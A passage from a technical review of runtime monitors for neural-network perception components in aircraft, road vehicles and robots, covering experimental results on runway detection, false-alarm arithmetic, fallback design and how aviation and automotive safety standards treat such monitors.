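$$SG = \int_{D} p(x)\,\bigl(R^{S}_{(f,m)}(x)-R^{S}_{f}(x)\bigr)\,dx$$

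Here p(x) is the likelihood of input x within the operating domain D. A missed pedestrian on the pavement can now count for less than one in the road. The safety gain can also be negative, if the fallback does more harm than the errors it prevents. The runway version can't show this because it treats every rejection as safe. But the broader version requires predicting what would happen after each answer, and Guerin and colleagues accept that evaluators will usually have to approximate.

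### Results of the runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested YOLOv5-n, a small detector that can run in real time, on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which had appeared in training. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway or reported a box that did not match it closely enough, which happened in 20.2 per cent of the images. The last two columns of the table are derived from the others and do not appear in the paper.

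| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of errors caught | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Domain (approach cone) | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 23% | 22% |
| Distribution (image statistics) | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 20% | 21% |
| Internal-state (box method) | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 20% | 38% |
| Domain and distribution | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 37% | 21% |
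| Domain and internal-state | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 37% | 27% |
| Distribution and internal-state | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 35% | 26% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 48% | 24% |

Together the three monitors caught about half the detector's errors, but they also wrongly rejected 31 per cent of all images.

If a monitor rejected images at random, 20 per cent of its alarms would be right, because the detector gets 20 per cent of images wrong. The last column shows that the domain and distribution monitors did hardly any better. The domain monitor rejected 23 per cent of the images that the detector got wrong and 20 per cent of those that the detector got right. Each of these two monitors raised fewer than 500 alarms, so their small advantage over random rejection could be due to chance. Only the internal-state monitor clearly separated the detector's wrong answers from its right ones.

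The monitors also did not make accepted answers much more trustworthy. With all three monitors, the system discarded 41 per cent of the images, and the detector was still wrong on 17.7 per cent of the rest. With only the domain and internal-state monitors, the system discarded 28 per cent, and the detector was wrong on 17.6 per cent of the rest. A designer who looked only at accuracy would prefer no monitor, since accuracy is 79.8 per cent without monitors and 58.4 per cent with all three.

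The domain monitor reduced availability in these tests as much because of the choice of images as because of its design. As a precaution, it rejects all images from outside the approach cone, even if the detector handles them correctly, and about a fifth of the test images came from there. An aircraft on a stable approach would stay inside the cone, so the monitor should raise far fewer alarms in service.

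### A rule that the experiment left out

Dario and colleagues did not test the simple rule that the detector must report exactly one box, but the published figures allow a rough estimate of its effect. The detector found 78.1 per cent of the runways, and 86.9 per cent of its boxes were correct. It therefore reported about 0.9 boxes per image (0.781 / 0.869), so at least 10 per cent of the images had no box. A monitor that required exactly one box would have caught all of these errors and rejected no correct answer. That is about the same safety gain as the three tested monitors achieved together, with no loss of availability.

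The estimate is uncertain because the published figures don't quite agree. If the detector missed 21.9 per cent of the runways, at least 21.9 per cent of the images should count as errors, but the published figure is 20.2. Adjusting the 21.9 figure to fit the 20.2 lowers the estimate to 8 per cent. The estimate also covers the less dangerous errors, in which the detector returns no box and so gives the landing system no false position to follow. The rule would still accept a single box around the taxiway.

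The internal-state monitor examines values that belong to reported boxes, so it presumably raises no alarm when an image has none. If so, all the errors it caught were in the 10 to 12 per cent of images that had both an error and at least one reported box, and it caught at least a third of those.

### Results on corrupted images

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues damaged the same images in five ways, each at three strengths. They left out the domain monitor because the damage did not alter the recorded position. The table shows eight of the fifteen cases.

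| Damage | Detector wrong | Distribution: safety gain | Distribution: availability cost | Internal-state: safety gain | Internal-state: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, strong | 60.5% | 60.5% | 39.5% | 20.4% | 9.8% |
| Defocus blur, weak | 24.6% | 7.3% | 26.7% | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1% | 42.1% | 57.9% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| Fog, strong | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
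| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Random noise, weak | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| Random noise, medium | 60.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 3.7% | 14.6% |
| Random noise, strong | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

In five of the fifteen cases, the distribution monitor's safety gain and availability cost add up to 100 per cent, which means that it rejected every image. Switching the detector off would have had the same effect, so the monitor's excellent safety gain is misleading on its own. In strong fog, the monitor rejected 95 per cent of all images, although the detector was right on 71 per cent of them.

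By contrast, medium-strength frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, almost doubled the detector's errors, yet the monitor rejected 19 per cent of the images, the same share as without the blur. The four image statistics evidently change a lot with some kinds of damage and hardly at all with others.

The internal-state monitor did worse than chance on noisy images. At medium noise strength, the detector was wrong on 60 per cent of the images, but only 20 per cent of the monitor's alarms were right. Perhaps the detector often drew no box because of the noise, so the monitor had nothing to reject.

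### Combining monitors

In the runway experiment, the system rejected an image if any monitor raised an alarm. With the full set of monitors, the combined gain was 9.7 per cent, while the individual gains add up to 12.7 per cent. Dario and colleagues say that the combined gains nearly match the sum of the individual ones, which is generous for the full set. If each monitor had caught its share of the errors independently of the others, the combined gain would have been about 10.2 per cent, so the monitors complement one another, but no better than unrelated ones would.

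An alternative is to require alarms from at least two of the three monitors. The published results for single monitors, pairs and the full set allow this outcome to be calculated. At least two monitors raised alarms on about 2.5 per cent of images that were errors and 5.8 per cent that were not. On this test, such a vote would have done worse than the internal-state monitor alone, which caught 4.0 per cent and raised false alarms on 6.6 per cent. A vote helps if the monitors agree mainly on errors, but the two input monitors did not agree mainly on errors.

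An "any alarm" rule did better in *ReAP* (2026), which tests monitors on robots that fold cloth, stack plates and pick up cubes. One part of the monitor checks what has already happened for signs of failure, and the other predicts the consequences of the next actions. Raising an alarm on either signal gave earlier alarms and improved a combined score for accuracy and timing in all four test settings. On the three tasks with real robots, the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm, was between 71 and 90 per cent. This measure gives the two shares equal weight however rare failures are. The robots failed in 25 to 50 per cent of attempts. The extra false alarms from a second signal would matter much more for a machine that almost always succeeds.

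### No comparison of all three designs

The runway experiment comes closest to a side-by-side test, but it covers only two input monitors and an internal-state monitor. It has no output criterion, no independent sensing channel whose result is compared with the detector's box, and no consistency check like the one Valentin and colleagues built for the same task. No published experiment seems to test an input monitor, an output monitor and an independent channel on the same component with the same data. Claims that one design is better than another therefore rest on argument, or on comparisons between studies that used different components and defined errors differently.

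The experiment has other limits. All the images were synthetic. The domain monitor used the exact position recorded with each image, whereas a real GPS has errors. The researchers judged each image on its own, so the results don't cover errors that persist across images. The monitors were deliberately simple, and a better one might reject far fewer correct answers. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors left too little availability for safety-critical systems, and they left a proper analysis of this loss to later work.

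### Why most alarms may be false

A 20 per cent error rate is useful in an experiment because it provides plenty of errors to catch, but no aircraft would fly with such a detector. A better detector would make fewer errors, so a smaller share of the monitor's alarms would be correct, even if the monitor stayed as good.

Let e be the share of cases in which the component is wrong, d the share of those errors that the monitor catches, and a the share of correct answers that it rejects. The share of alarms that are right is then

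$$\frac{e\,d}{e\,d+(1-e)\,a}$$

A hypothetical monitor with d at 99 per cent and a at 1 per cent would be far better than any in the runway experiment.

| Component wrong in | Share of alarms that are right | False alarms for each error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 case in 5 | 96% | 0.04 |
| 1 case in 100 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 case in 10,000 | 1% | 101 |
| 1 case in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | about 10,100 |

Suppose a "case" is a whole approach, the runway detector goes wrong on one approach in 10,000, and an airline flies 1,000 approaches a day. The monitor would cause ten unnecessary go-arounds every day and one justified go-around about every ten days. Over 1,000 days it would miss about one error, whereas without it the airline would have about 100 dangerous approaches.

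A monitor may be well worth having even if 99 per cent of its alarms are false, because 101 needless go-arounds very likely do less harm than one landing on a taxiway. But the airline might not accept the delays, and a crew that has known only false alarms may hesitate when a real one comes. For half the alarms to be correct, the monitor would have to reject only about one in 10,000 sound approaches.

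False-alarm rates per image are hard to convert into rates per approach. The internal-state monitor's 6.6 per cent could mean that it rejects every image on one approach in 15, or that it rejects a few images on every approach. In the first case, one approach in 15 would end in a needless go-around. In the second, the outcome depends on whether a brief alarm triggers the fallback. For robots, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends reporting false stops per scheduled operating hour, along with missed failures and the time from a detectable deviation to the protective response. Researchers could apply the same measures to vehicles but would need continuous recordings instead of separate images.

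### A taxiing aircraft with four monitors

An older demonstration shows how a design can avoid many false alarms by monitoring the vehicle instead of each output of its neural network. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents work by Collins Aerospace on an aircraft that steers itself along a runway or taxiway. A neural network estimates the position of the centreline from camera images. The monitoring system has to keep the aircraft on the pavement and avoid unnecessary stops. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, and Stanford University, the University of Minnesota and the Kestrel Institute took part in the wider project.

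Three monitors estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline. A fourth checks whether the camera image resembles the training data. From Ferreira and colleagues' description, it appears to do this by reconstructing the image.

| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | adds up measured velocity over time | first choice |
| Conventional vision | finds the painted line by its edges and pattern | if GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
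| Inertial | adds up measured acceleration over time | if both of the others are unavailable |
| Confidence | compares the image with the training data | to allow recovery after the aircraft has slowed or stopped |

The order makes sense because of how errors grow. If the measured sideways velocity is wrong by 5 centimetres per second, the estimated position is wrong by 3 metres after a minute. An error of only 1 centimetre per second squared in the acceleration adds up to 18 metres in the same time. The vision monitor does not drift like this, so its result resets the GPS estimate, and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate available. But a wrong vision result can spread to the other two.

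The switching logic has two parts. A selector picks the monitor with the highest confidence at that moment. A contingency manager then uses the chosen estimate, together with the aircraft's braking profile, to predict where the aircraft would stop, and issues one of three commands:

1. NORMAL leaves the network in charge of steering.
2. SLOW reduces speed, which shortens the stopping distance and gives the network's estimate and the monitor's time to improve.
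3. HALT stops the aircraft.

For example, an aircraft moving at 10 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it is heading 3 degrees away from the centreline, it drifts 1.3 metres sideways while stopping. At half the speed, it needs 6.25 metres and drifts only 0.3 metres. Slowing down therefore lets the aircraft get closer to the edge before it has to stop, which avoids some stops.

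The team tested the system with networks it had deliberately trained badly. One, trained only on morning images, had to steer at four in the afternoon, when the shadows fall differently, and another, trained only on afternoon images, had to steer at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), the accompanying conference paper, likewise claims in its abstract that the architecture maintained safety despite defects in the network.

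This is weak evidence about how often the system works. The slides compare runs before and after the monitors were added, but they don't give the number of runs, missed departures or unnecessary stops. They do show a plausible way to combine designs. The network's mistakes cause no alarm as long as the aircraft stays near the centreline. However, the system acts only when a departure is already developing. That is acceptable on the ground, where the aircraft can stop within a few metres, but an aircraft about to touch down cannot stop like that.

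Cofer's team used automated tools to generate the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that they were correct. The slides still include the question of whether anyone can define monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. This seems possible for a painted line. The team next worked on collision avoidance in the air. Cofer (2023) reports that formal analysis of a Boeing network for this task found an unintended behaviour, in which the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Engineers can thus use analysis before the flight to learn which situations a monitor most needs to cover.

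### Time left to act

An alarm helps only if it leaves enough time for the fallback. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that developers specify the signal, its update rate, the threshold, the required response and the response deadline for each condition they monitor. It also lists ways monitors fail, including stale data and too many alerts.

The deadline for an alarm depends on the car's stopping distance and the delay before it brakes. The car in the Simplex example needed 33 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and every tenth of a second before the brakes act adds 2 metres. If the image is 0.1 seconds old, the monitor waits for three more frames at ten per second, and the calculation takes 0.1 seconds, the car needs 43 metres. Handing over to a driver who takes four seconds to react would add another 80 metres. An alarm about an obstacle 60 metres ahead is therefore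 early enough for automatic braking but too late for a handover.

For the landing aircraft, the time left depends on where the error occurs. At 70 metres per second, the aircraft has about 79 seconds left at 3 nautical miles, 13 seconds at half a nautical mile, and 2 seconds at the near end of the approach cone. A fixed waiting time is a poor choice because waiting one second to rule out a brief error uses almost none of the remaining time at the start of the approach but half of it at the end.

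Computing time also matters. The robot controller in *ReAP* takes 67 milliseconds to choose its next actions. Two of the monitors tested with it took 224 and 776 milliseconds, so the controller could have run eleven more times before the slower one finished. *ReAP*'s own detector needs about 10 milliseconds, but its predictor needs 81.

### When the fallback causes harm

If the fallback is dangerous, rare failures make false alarms a safety problem as well as a nuisance. Suppose emergency braking on a motorway causes a rear-end collision once in 1,000 times. If the component is wrong in one case in 10,000, the invented monitor raises 101 false alarms for each error it catches, and these cause about 0.1 collisions. The monitor is probably worth having. If the component is wrong in only one case in a million, the monitor raises 10,100 false alarms for each error it catches, and these cause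 about ten collisions. The monitor now makes the car less safe, even though only the component's error rate has changed. The simplified measures cannot show this negative safety gain.

One remedy is a milder response. Slowing down, as in the taxiing demonstration, is less disruptive than stopping and leaves time for a second check. Ferreira and colleagues describe other options. The system can remove haze from an image and run the detector again, switch to a backup sensor, or examine a doubtful area with a higher-resolution sensor that would be too slow or use too much power to run continuously. If a classifier cannot distinguish between "car" and "truck", the system could use the broader label "vehicle", which may be enough for planning. Ferreira and colleagues note that most studies of monitors do not examine what the system should do after an alarm.

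The other remedy is to ignore harmless errors, which hazard analysis can identify in advance. Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues try to identify them while the car is driving (*System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024).

### Testing the monitor and the recovery together

Chakraborty and colleagues built a monitor, SPARQ, that checks whether a car's planned path is still safe after a perception error and proposes another path if it isn't. SPARQ receives the scene, the plan and a report from a separate perception monitor, such as the estimated position and speed of a vehicle the car has missed. A full calculation of what might happen next was too slow to run in the car, so the researchers ran it in advance on many scenes and trained a neural network to imitate the results.

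The network's training examples came from recorded driving. Most were made by deleting a road user from a scene, letting a planner choose paths without it, and scoring those paths with the road user restored. The score follows a ranking of seven rules, with avoiding collisions first and staying on the road second, so a path that breaks the speed limit to avoid a crash still scores well. On scenes from Las Vegas that it had not trained on, the network wrongly flagged 8.1 per cent of safe plans and missed 8.5 per cent of unsafe ones. It could make 42 checks per second.

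SPARQ's speed of 42 checks per second is promising, but an 8.1 per cent false-alarm rate would be far too high for continuous use. If ordinary driving gave the same rate, there would be about three false alarms every second. The rate may well be different, because the researchers simulated a perception failure in each training example. SPARQ also depends on another monitor to notice the missed road user and estimate where it is, which is the hardest part of the problem. SPARQ is itself difficult to verify because it is a neural network.

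Tests of the whole system can reveal failures that tests on individual images miss. Ferreira and colleagues cite a study by Haq and colleagues in which simulated driving exposed several safety violations that offline tests had missed. They also describe how Stocco and colleagues replayed the same simulated trips with and without a monitor, which shows how many dangerous situations the monitor prevented. Such a test can also measure the harm from needless interventions if the simulation includes traffic behind the car.

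Tests can also show whether the vehicle still completes its mission. A car that avoided every collision by stopping at the first alarm would score well on safety but fail the mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a monitor that rejects any command that would lead to danger or leave the car unable to complete its route. The tests varied the traffic, the position of the checkpoints and when the fault began. The car completed more missions with this monitor than with the faulty planner alone or with monitors that considered only immediate driving risk.

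## What safety standards and regulators ask for

Most certification documents state what a developer has to demonstrate and leave the monitor's design open, but their conditions make some designs much easier to approve than others. As of late 2026, few of the provisions on machine learning are binding. Most are guidance, drafts or voluntary standards, which gain force when a regulator accepts them or a customer writes them into a contract.

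### EASA's guidance on machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses monitors in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. Issue 2 covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and three of its objectives correspond to monitor designs.

| Objective | What the system should be able to monitor | Design |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-05 | whether inputs are within the operating domain, in both range and distribution | input monitor |
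| EXP-06 | whether outputs are within the specified performance limits | output monitor |
| EXP-07 | whether confidence in the outputs is at the specified level | output or internal-state monitor |

EXP-05 includes the distribution of the inputs, so limits on height and speed would probably not satisfy it for a camera system. EASA accepts that monitoring the boundaries can be simple for a few measured values and much more complicated for images, for which it suggests a discriminator that detects out-of-distribution inputs. EXP-06 looks harder to meet, since measuring performance in flight seems to require knowing the true answer. For the runway detector, a prediction from GPS and a map might serve as a substitute.

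EASA also separates the operating domain of the whole system from the narrower domain of the learned component, much as the air-taxi team did. If an input is outside only the component's domain, other functions, such as a conventional algorithm, should still deliver the intended behaviour. If it is outside the system's domain, the intended function is no longer possible, so alerts and procedures have to keep the operation safe.

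The concept paper also includes an output monitor with a conventional backup as an optional extra layer. Developers decide whether they need it after checking how well they have met the objectives for explainability and learning assurance (the evidence about data and training). They are more likely to need it when the component is more critical and has greater authority. They cannot use it to make up for gaps in the safety assessment or information security. EASA says the layer's safety requirements may include independence from the learned component, which allows a separate sensing channel but does not require one.

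A learned component's assurance level limits what it may do. Aviation engineers grade each item of software or hardware from A to E, with levels A and B for items whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. EASA will initially accept only learned components that contain no level A or B items. A detector that guided a landing with nothing else to check it would very probably need level A or B, so for now it could serve only in a less critical role.

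The concept paper can affect a particular aircraft because EASA may refer to it in a certification review item, a document that settles a special issue within one certification project. However, the paper is not law, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance.

### EASA's rule proposals

The formal rules are still at the proposal stage. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The notice proposes detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which EASA wants to support the aviation domains named in the Act first and to allow for others later (EASA, 2026). In a report of 10 September, Ryan (2026) describes the agency as moving toward requirements for individual domains.

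EASA also released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA's announcement (2026), the proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. Under Issue 2, a monitor can rely on a pilot to respond to an alert, but an aircraft with nobody on board or watching needs a fallback that works by itself.

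### The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for machine learning in aircraft, which will be numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. Its completion date has slipped repeatedly. EUROCAE's page on the working group gave a target of 31 December 2025. Slides that SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) presented in August 2025 gave June 2026, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), published in June, gives December 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft, but the standard is unfinished, so applicants cannot yet show compliance with it.

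EUROCAE calls the document a process standard for development and certification approval, so it will probably affect how engineers produce their evidence more than which monitor they choose. Fateh Kaakai, one of the working group's two chairs, led the work on describing an operating domain through data. If the final standard follows that approach, input monitors would have a better-defined boundary to check.

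### ASTM F3269 and the monitor's own inputs

ASTM F3269, a standard from the US-based ASTM International, comes closer to prescribing an architecture. It covers aircraft functions, learned or not, that are too complex to verify by conventional means. As in Simplex, a trusted monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to exceed a predefined limit and, if so, switches to a trusted recovery function. This is an output monitor because it checks the behaviour that the function's commands produce.

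The practice also requires an input manager to establish that the monitor's own input data are valid before the monitor relies on them. This addresses the weakness of basic Simplex when the estimated position is wrong. On the landing aircraft, the monitor would more naturally use GPS and inertial measurements with their own checks than the position calculated from the runway detector's box.

ASTM standards are voluntary, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can accept one as a way of complying with its regulations. AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* reports that the FAA accepted one such standard, F3264-25, for 65 sections of its airworthiness rules. Manufacturers may still propose other methods, subject to FAA acceptance. If the FAA accepted F3269 on the same terms, its architecture would become a recognised but optional route to approval.

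### UL 4600, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, requires a safety case but leaves the design to the developer. The safety case must cover what happens when the vehicle leaves its operating domain, so some form of input monitoring is hard to avoid. The developer can count an output monitor or an independent channel toward the safety case only with supporting evidence.

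A safety case also has to remain valid after the vehicle goes on sale. Hodge and colleagues argue that, because the environment changes, the system should keep checking its safety requirements in operation and log any violation that would invalidate the case. Developers then need a plan for responding immediately to each kind of alert, assessing its impact and correcting the problem. A monitor's log can therefore be useful even when the fallback has prevented an accident.

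ISO 21448 (2022), the standard on safety of the intended functionality, addresses hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a detector missing a pedestrian in fog. A conventional diagnostic check would not be enough to catch such a miss, because the detector's hardware and software may be working as designed. The standard allows engineers to reduce these hazards in several ways, including better or different sensors, tighter limits on where the function may operate, and a handover to the driver. Monitors that use the component's inputs, its outputs or independent sensors can all fit within the standard.

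ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts ISO 21448 and the car industry's functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, to artificial intelligence. It covers architectural and operational measures, so monitoring and redundancy can both contribute to the safety argument, but it does not recommend one design over others. It is a publicly available specification, which is more provisional than a full ISO standard. Each of the three documents is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract adopts it.

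### Moving the requirement from component to monitor

Functional-safety standards provide the strongest incentive to choose a particular design. IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial electronic systems, grades safety functions from SIL 1 to SIL 4 according to how much protection they must provide. ISO 26262 has a similar scale for cars, from ASIL A to ASIL D. Below ASIL A is "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough.

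Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, explain how a monitor can change the grade of a learned component:

1. A hazard analysis assigns a level, say SIL 3, to the function that the learned component performs.
2. Engineers add a monitor outside the component that can stop it or replace its output with a safe value.
3. They search for common-cause failures and for cascading failures, in which a fault in one part spreads to the other, and remove the causes.
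4. If the two parts are then sufficiently independent, engineers develop the monitor to SIL 3 and treat the learned component as non-safety-related.

The independence requirement, which comes from the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, is essentially that a failure of the non-safety part must not be able to cause a dangerous failure of the safety part. A monitor that shares a processor with a neural network could fail this test if the network can use up all the computing time. Applying the test closely resembles imagining that an attacker controls the learned component.

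When the monitor carries the safety requirement, nobody has to prove that the neural network meets SIL 3, which may be impossible, and the supplier can retrain the network without repeating that proof. However, the monitor has to prevent every hazard that the original requirement covered, because the standard no longer allows the manufacturer to rely on the network being correct. If a braking monitor detected only cars, the neural network would still have to meet the requirement to protect pedestrians.

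ISO 26262 also allows engineers to divide a requirement between two independent parts. An ASIL D requirement can become D and QM, C and A, or B and B. Only the D and QM split exempts the learned component from special safety requirements, and the monitor must then meet all of them.

EASA is more cautious and does not allow developers to lower the assurance level of items inside a learned component, although separate learned components in one system may have different levels. The wording leaves some doubt about how far an external monitor could reduce the level of the learned component as a whole. EASA's 2026 conference paper follows the industrial reasoning more closely for AI tools that organisations use in their work, stating that a tool may need no qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its outputs.

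The ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469 (2024) applies functional-safety thinking to AI. It discusses measures such as redundant and diverse channels and a supervision function that keeps an AI system's behaviour within safe limits. A technical report contains no requirements, so it helps engineers justify these measures but does not oblige anyone to use them. ISO and IEC have since worked on a technical specification, TS 22440, that is meant to go further.

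### Why the trade favours simple monitors

A monitor that takes over a SIL 3 requirement needs the kind of evidence available for conventional software, including a precise specification, code that engineers can trace to it, and thorough tests. A rule that compares a distance with a braking distance can meet this standard, and so can a checker like the one in certified control.

Separate sensors help meet the other condition, sufficient independence, because they remove some of the common causes of failure that the safety analysis must address. Fog or a shared power supply can still affect both sets of sensors.

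A developer can therefore relax the requirements on the learned component more readily when the monitor applies a simple criterion to the output, using data from an independent sensing channel. An input monitor, the design EASA asks for most explicitly, seldom allows this because it accepts familiar images even when the component gets them wrong, and so cannot take over the full requirement.

Even if the learned component has a low safety level, the hazard analysis may assign unnecessary emergency braking its own level. If the component can trigger such braking, the monitor must limit that too.

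### Monitors that have to be learned

The trade does not work when a simple monitor cannot do the job, as in the emergency-braking dilemma. If a second neural network has to identify what is ahead of the car, it must meet the full safety requirement, and it has all the same difficulties that kept the first network from doing so.

Existing standards give little support to a learned monitor. Morikawa and Matsubara note that IEC 61508 does not recommend using artificial intelligence to correct faults. They also believe that current functional-safety standards forbid or strongly discourage both safety requirements that involve probabilistic behaviour and designs with an explicit probability of failing a requirement. A neural network behaves probabilistically and has such a probability of failure. Under EASA's initial limit, a learned monitor also could not take over a level A or B requirement.

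Delseny and colleagues trace the conflict to two differences. Learning algorithms are fundamentally stochastic, whereas conventional ones are essentially deterministic, and a learned component's behaviour comes from data rather than instructions. Both differences apply to a monitor as much as to the component it checks. The European pilots' association ECA has a related concern. In a statement carried by Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it insists that calling a system "AI" does not make a lower level of control or understanding possible or necessary.

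### The case for accepting statistical evidence

Supporters of learned monitors can reply that a monitor should be judged by how often it misses dangerous errors, which tests can measure however the monitor is built. For a task such as recognising pedestrians, requiring a conventionally verified monitor may mean having no monitor.

Two of Morikawa and Matsubara's five safety concepts are statistical: a quantitative estimate of the dangerous failure rate, and proof from previous use. EASA wants performance measurements to yield a conservative estimate of how often a learned component fails, and suggests combining the error on known data with a margin for new data. If a certifier accepts such figures for the component, the same kind of figure should presumably carry some weight for the monitor. EASA also suggests an out-of-distribution discriminator for images, which leaves room for a learned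 monitor, at least at the lower assurance levels.

Certifiers have little practice with reliability figures for software. EASA points out that existing methods rely on a disciplined development process rather than quantifying software reliability, and reserve failure rates for hardware. It also concedes, citing Delseny and colleagues, that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging.

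The amount of testing is another obstacle. Suppose the component makes a dangerous error r times per hour, and the monitor may miss at most a share q of these errors. If the monitor catches all of n independent errors, a claim at 95 per cent confidence requires

$$(1-q)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

For a q of one in 1,000, that is about 3,000 errors, which sounds manageable. In ordinary operation, though, collecting them takes

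$$T \approx \frac{n}{r} = \frac{3}{r\,q}$$

hours. The product rq is the rate at which both fail, and showing that rate directly, by running the whole system without an accident, would take the same 3/(rq) hours. Dividing the problem into component and monitor saves no operating time by itself.

The table uses IEC 61508's limits on dangerous failures in continuous use to illustrate how much statistical evidence a learned function would need to meet equivalent limits. It is only an illustration because the standard applies these limits to random hardware failures.

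| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, less than | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 1,000 machines working 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 38 days |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1 year |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 10 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 103 years |

A company with a large fleet can therefore realistically gather statistical evidence at the lower levels. At the higher levels, developers would have to produce errors faster than they occur naturally, through simulation, altered images or recorded incidents. The result is then reliable only to the extent that those errors resemble the ones that occur in service. The test cases also need to be independent, since 3,000 consecutive frames of one missed pedestrian count as roughly one case.

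Retraining the component can also invalidate such evidence. Morikawa and Matsubara observe that engineers cannot trace the effects of retraining in detail, so they have to revalidate the whole system afterwards. This includes the monitor, even if it is unchanged. Terrosi and colleagues found that a monitor can become less effective when the component improves.

Morikawa and Matsubara propose another approach, which is to use three or more learned components with different inputs, or with different models and training data from separate teams. ISO 26262 treats three or more independent hardware faults as safe, and they believe the same might apply to simultaneous wrong answers. This would require the components to fail independently, which the experiments with separately written programs give good reason to doubt. Morikawa and Matsubara also acknowledge that each component may still need safety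 measures at the original level.

Other methods may have to supply evidence that testing cannot. A review cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) finds that no single method is enough at every level of criticality, and that formal verification, runtime monitoring and architectural constraints each meet only some certification objectives. Statistical evidence for a learned monitor would be easier to accept if a simple monitor with its own sensor covered the worst outcomes, because the learned monitor could then have a lower criticality level, for which a fleet might plausibly gather the evidence.

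### Status and legal force in late 2026

| Document | Sector | Design asked for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | aviation | input, output and confidence monitoring; backup and independence where needed | guidance; EASA can refer to it in individual projects |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 3 | aviation | extends the guidance to advanced automation | draft |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | aviation | specifications for trustworthy AI in general | proposal |
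| ED-324 / ARP6983 | aviation | development and assurance process | unfinished standard |
| ASTM F3269 | aviation | trusted output monitor with checked inputs and a recovery function | voluntary |
| UL 4600 | autonomous vehicles | any, if the safety case supports it; must cover leaving the operating domain | voluntary |
| ISO 21448 | road vehicles | any; includes limits on use and different sensors | voluntary |
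| ISO/PAS 8800 | road vehicles | any; includes architectural and operational measures | voluntary, provisional |
| ISO 26262 | road vehicles | rewards an independent monitor | voluntary |
| IEC 61508 | industrial systems | rewards an independent monitor that meets the full requirement | voluntary |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | all sectors | discusses supervision, redundancy and diversity | information only |
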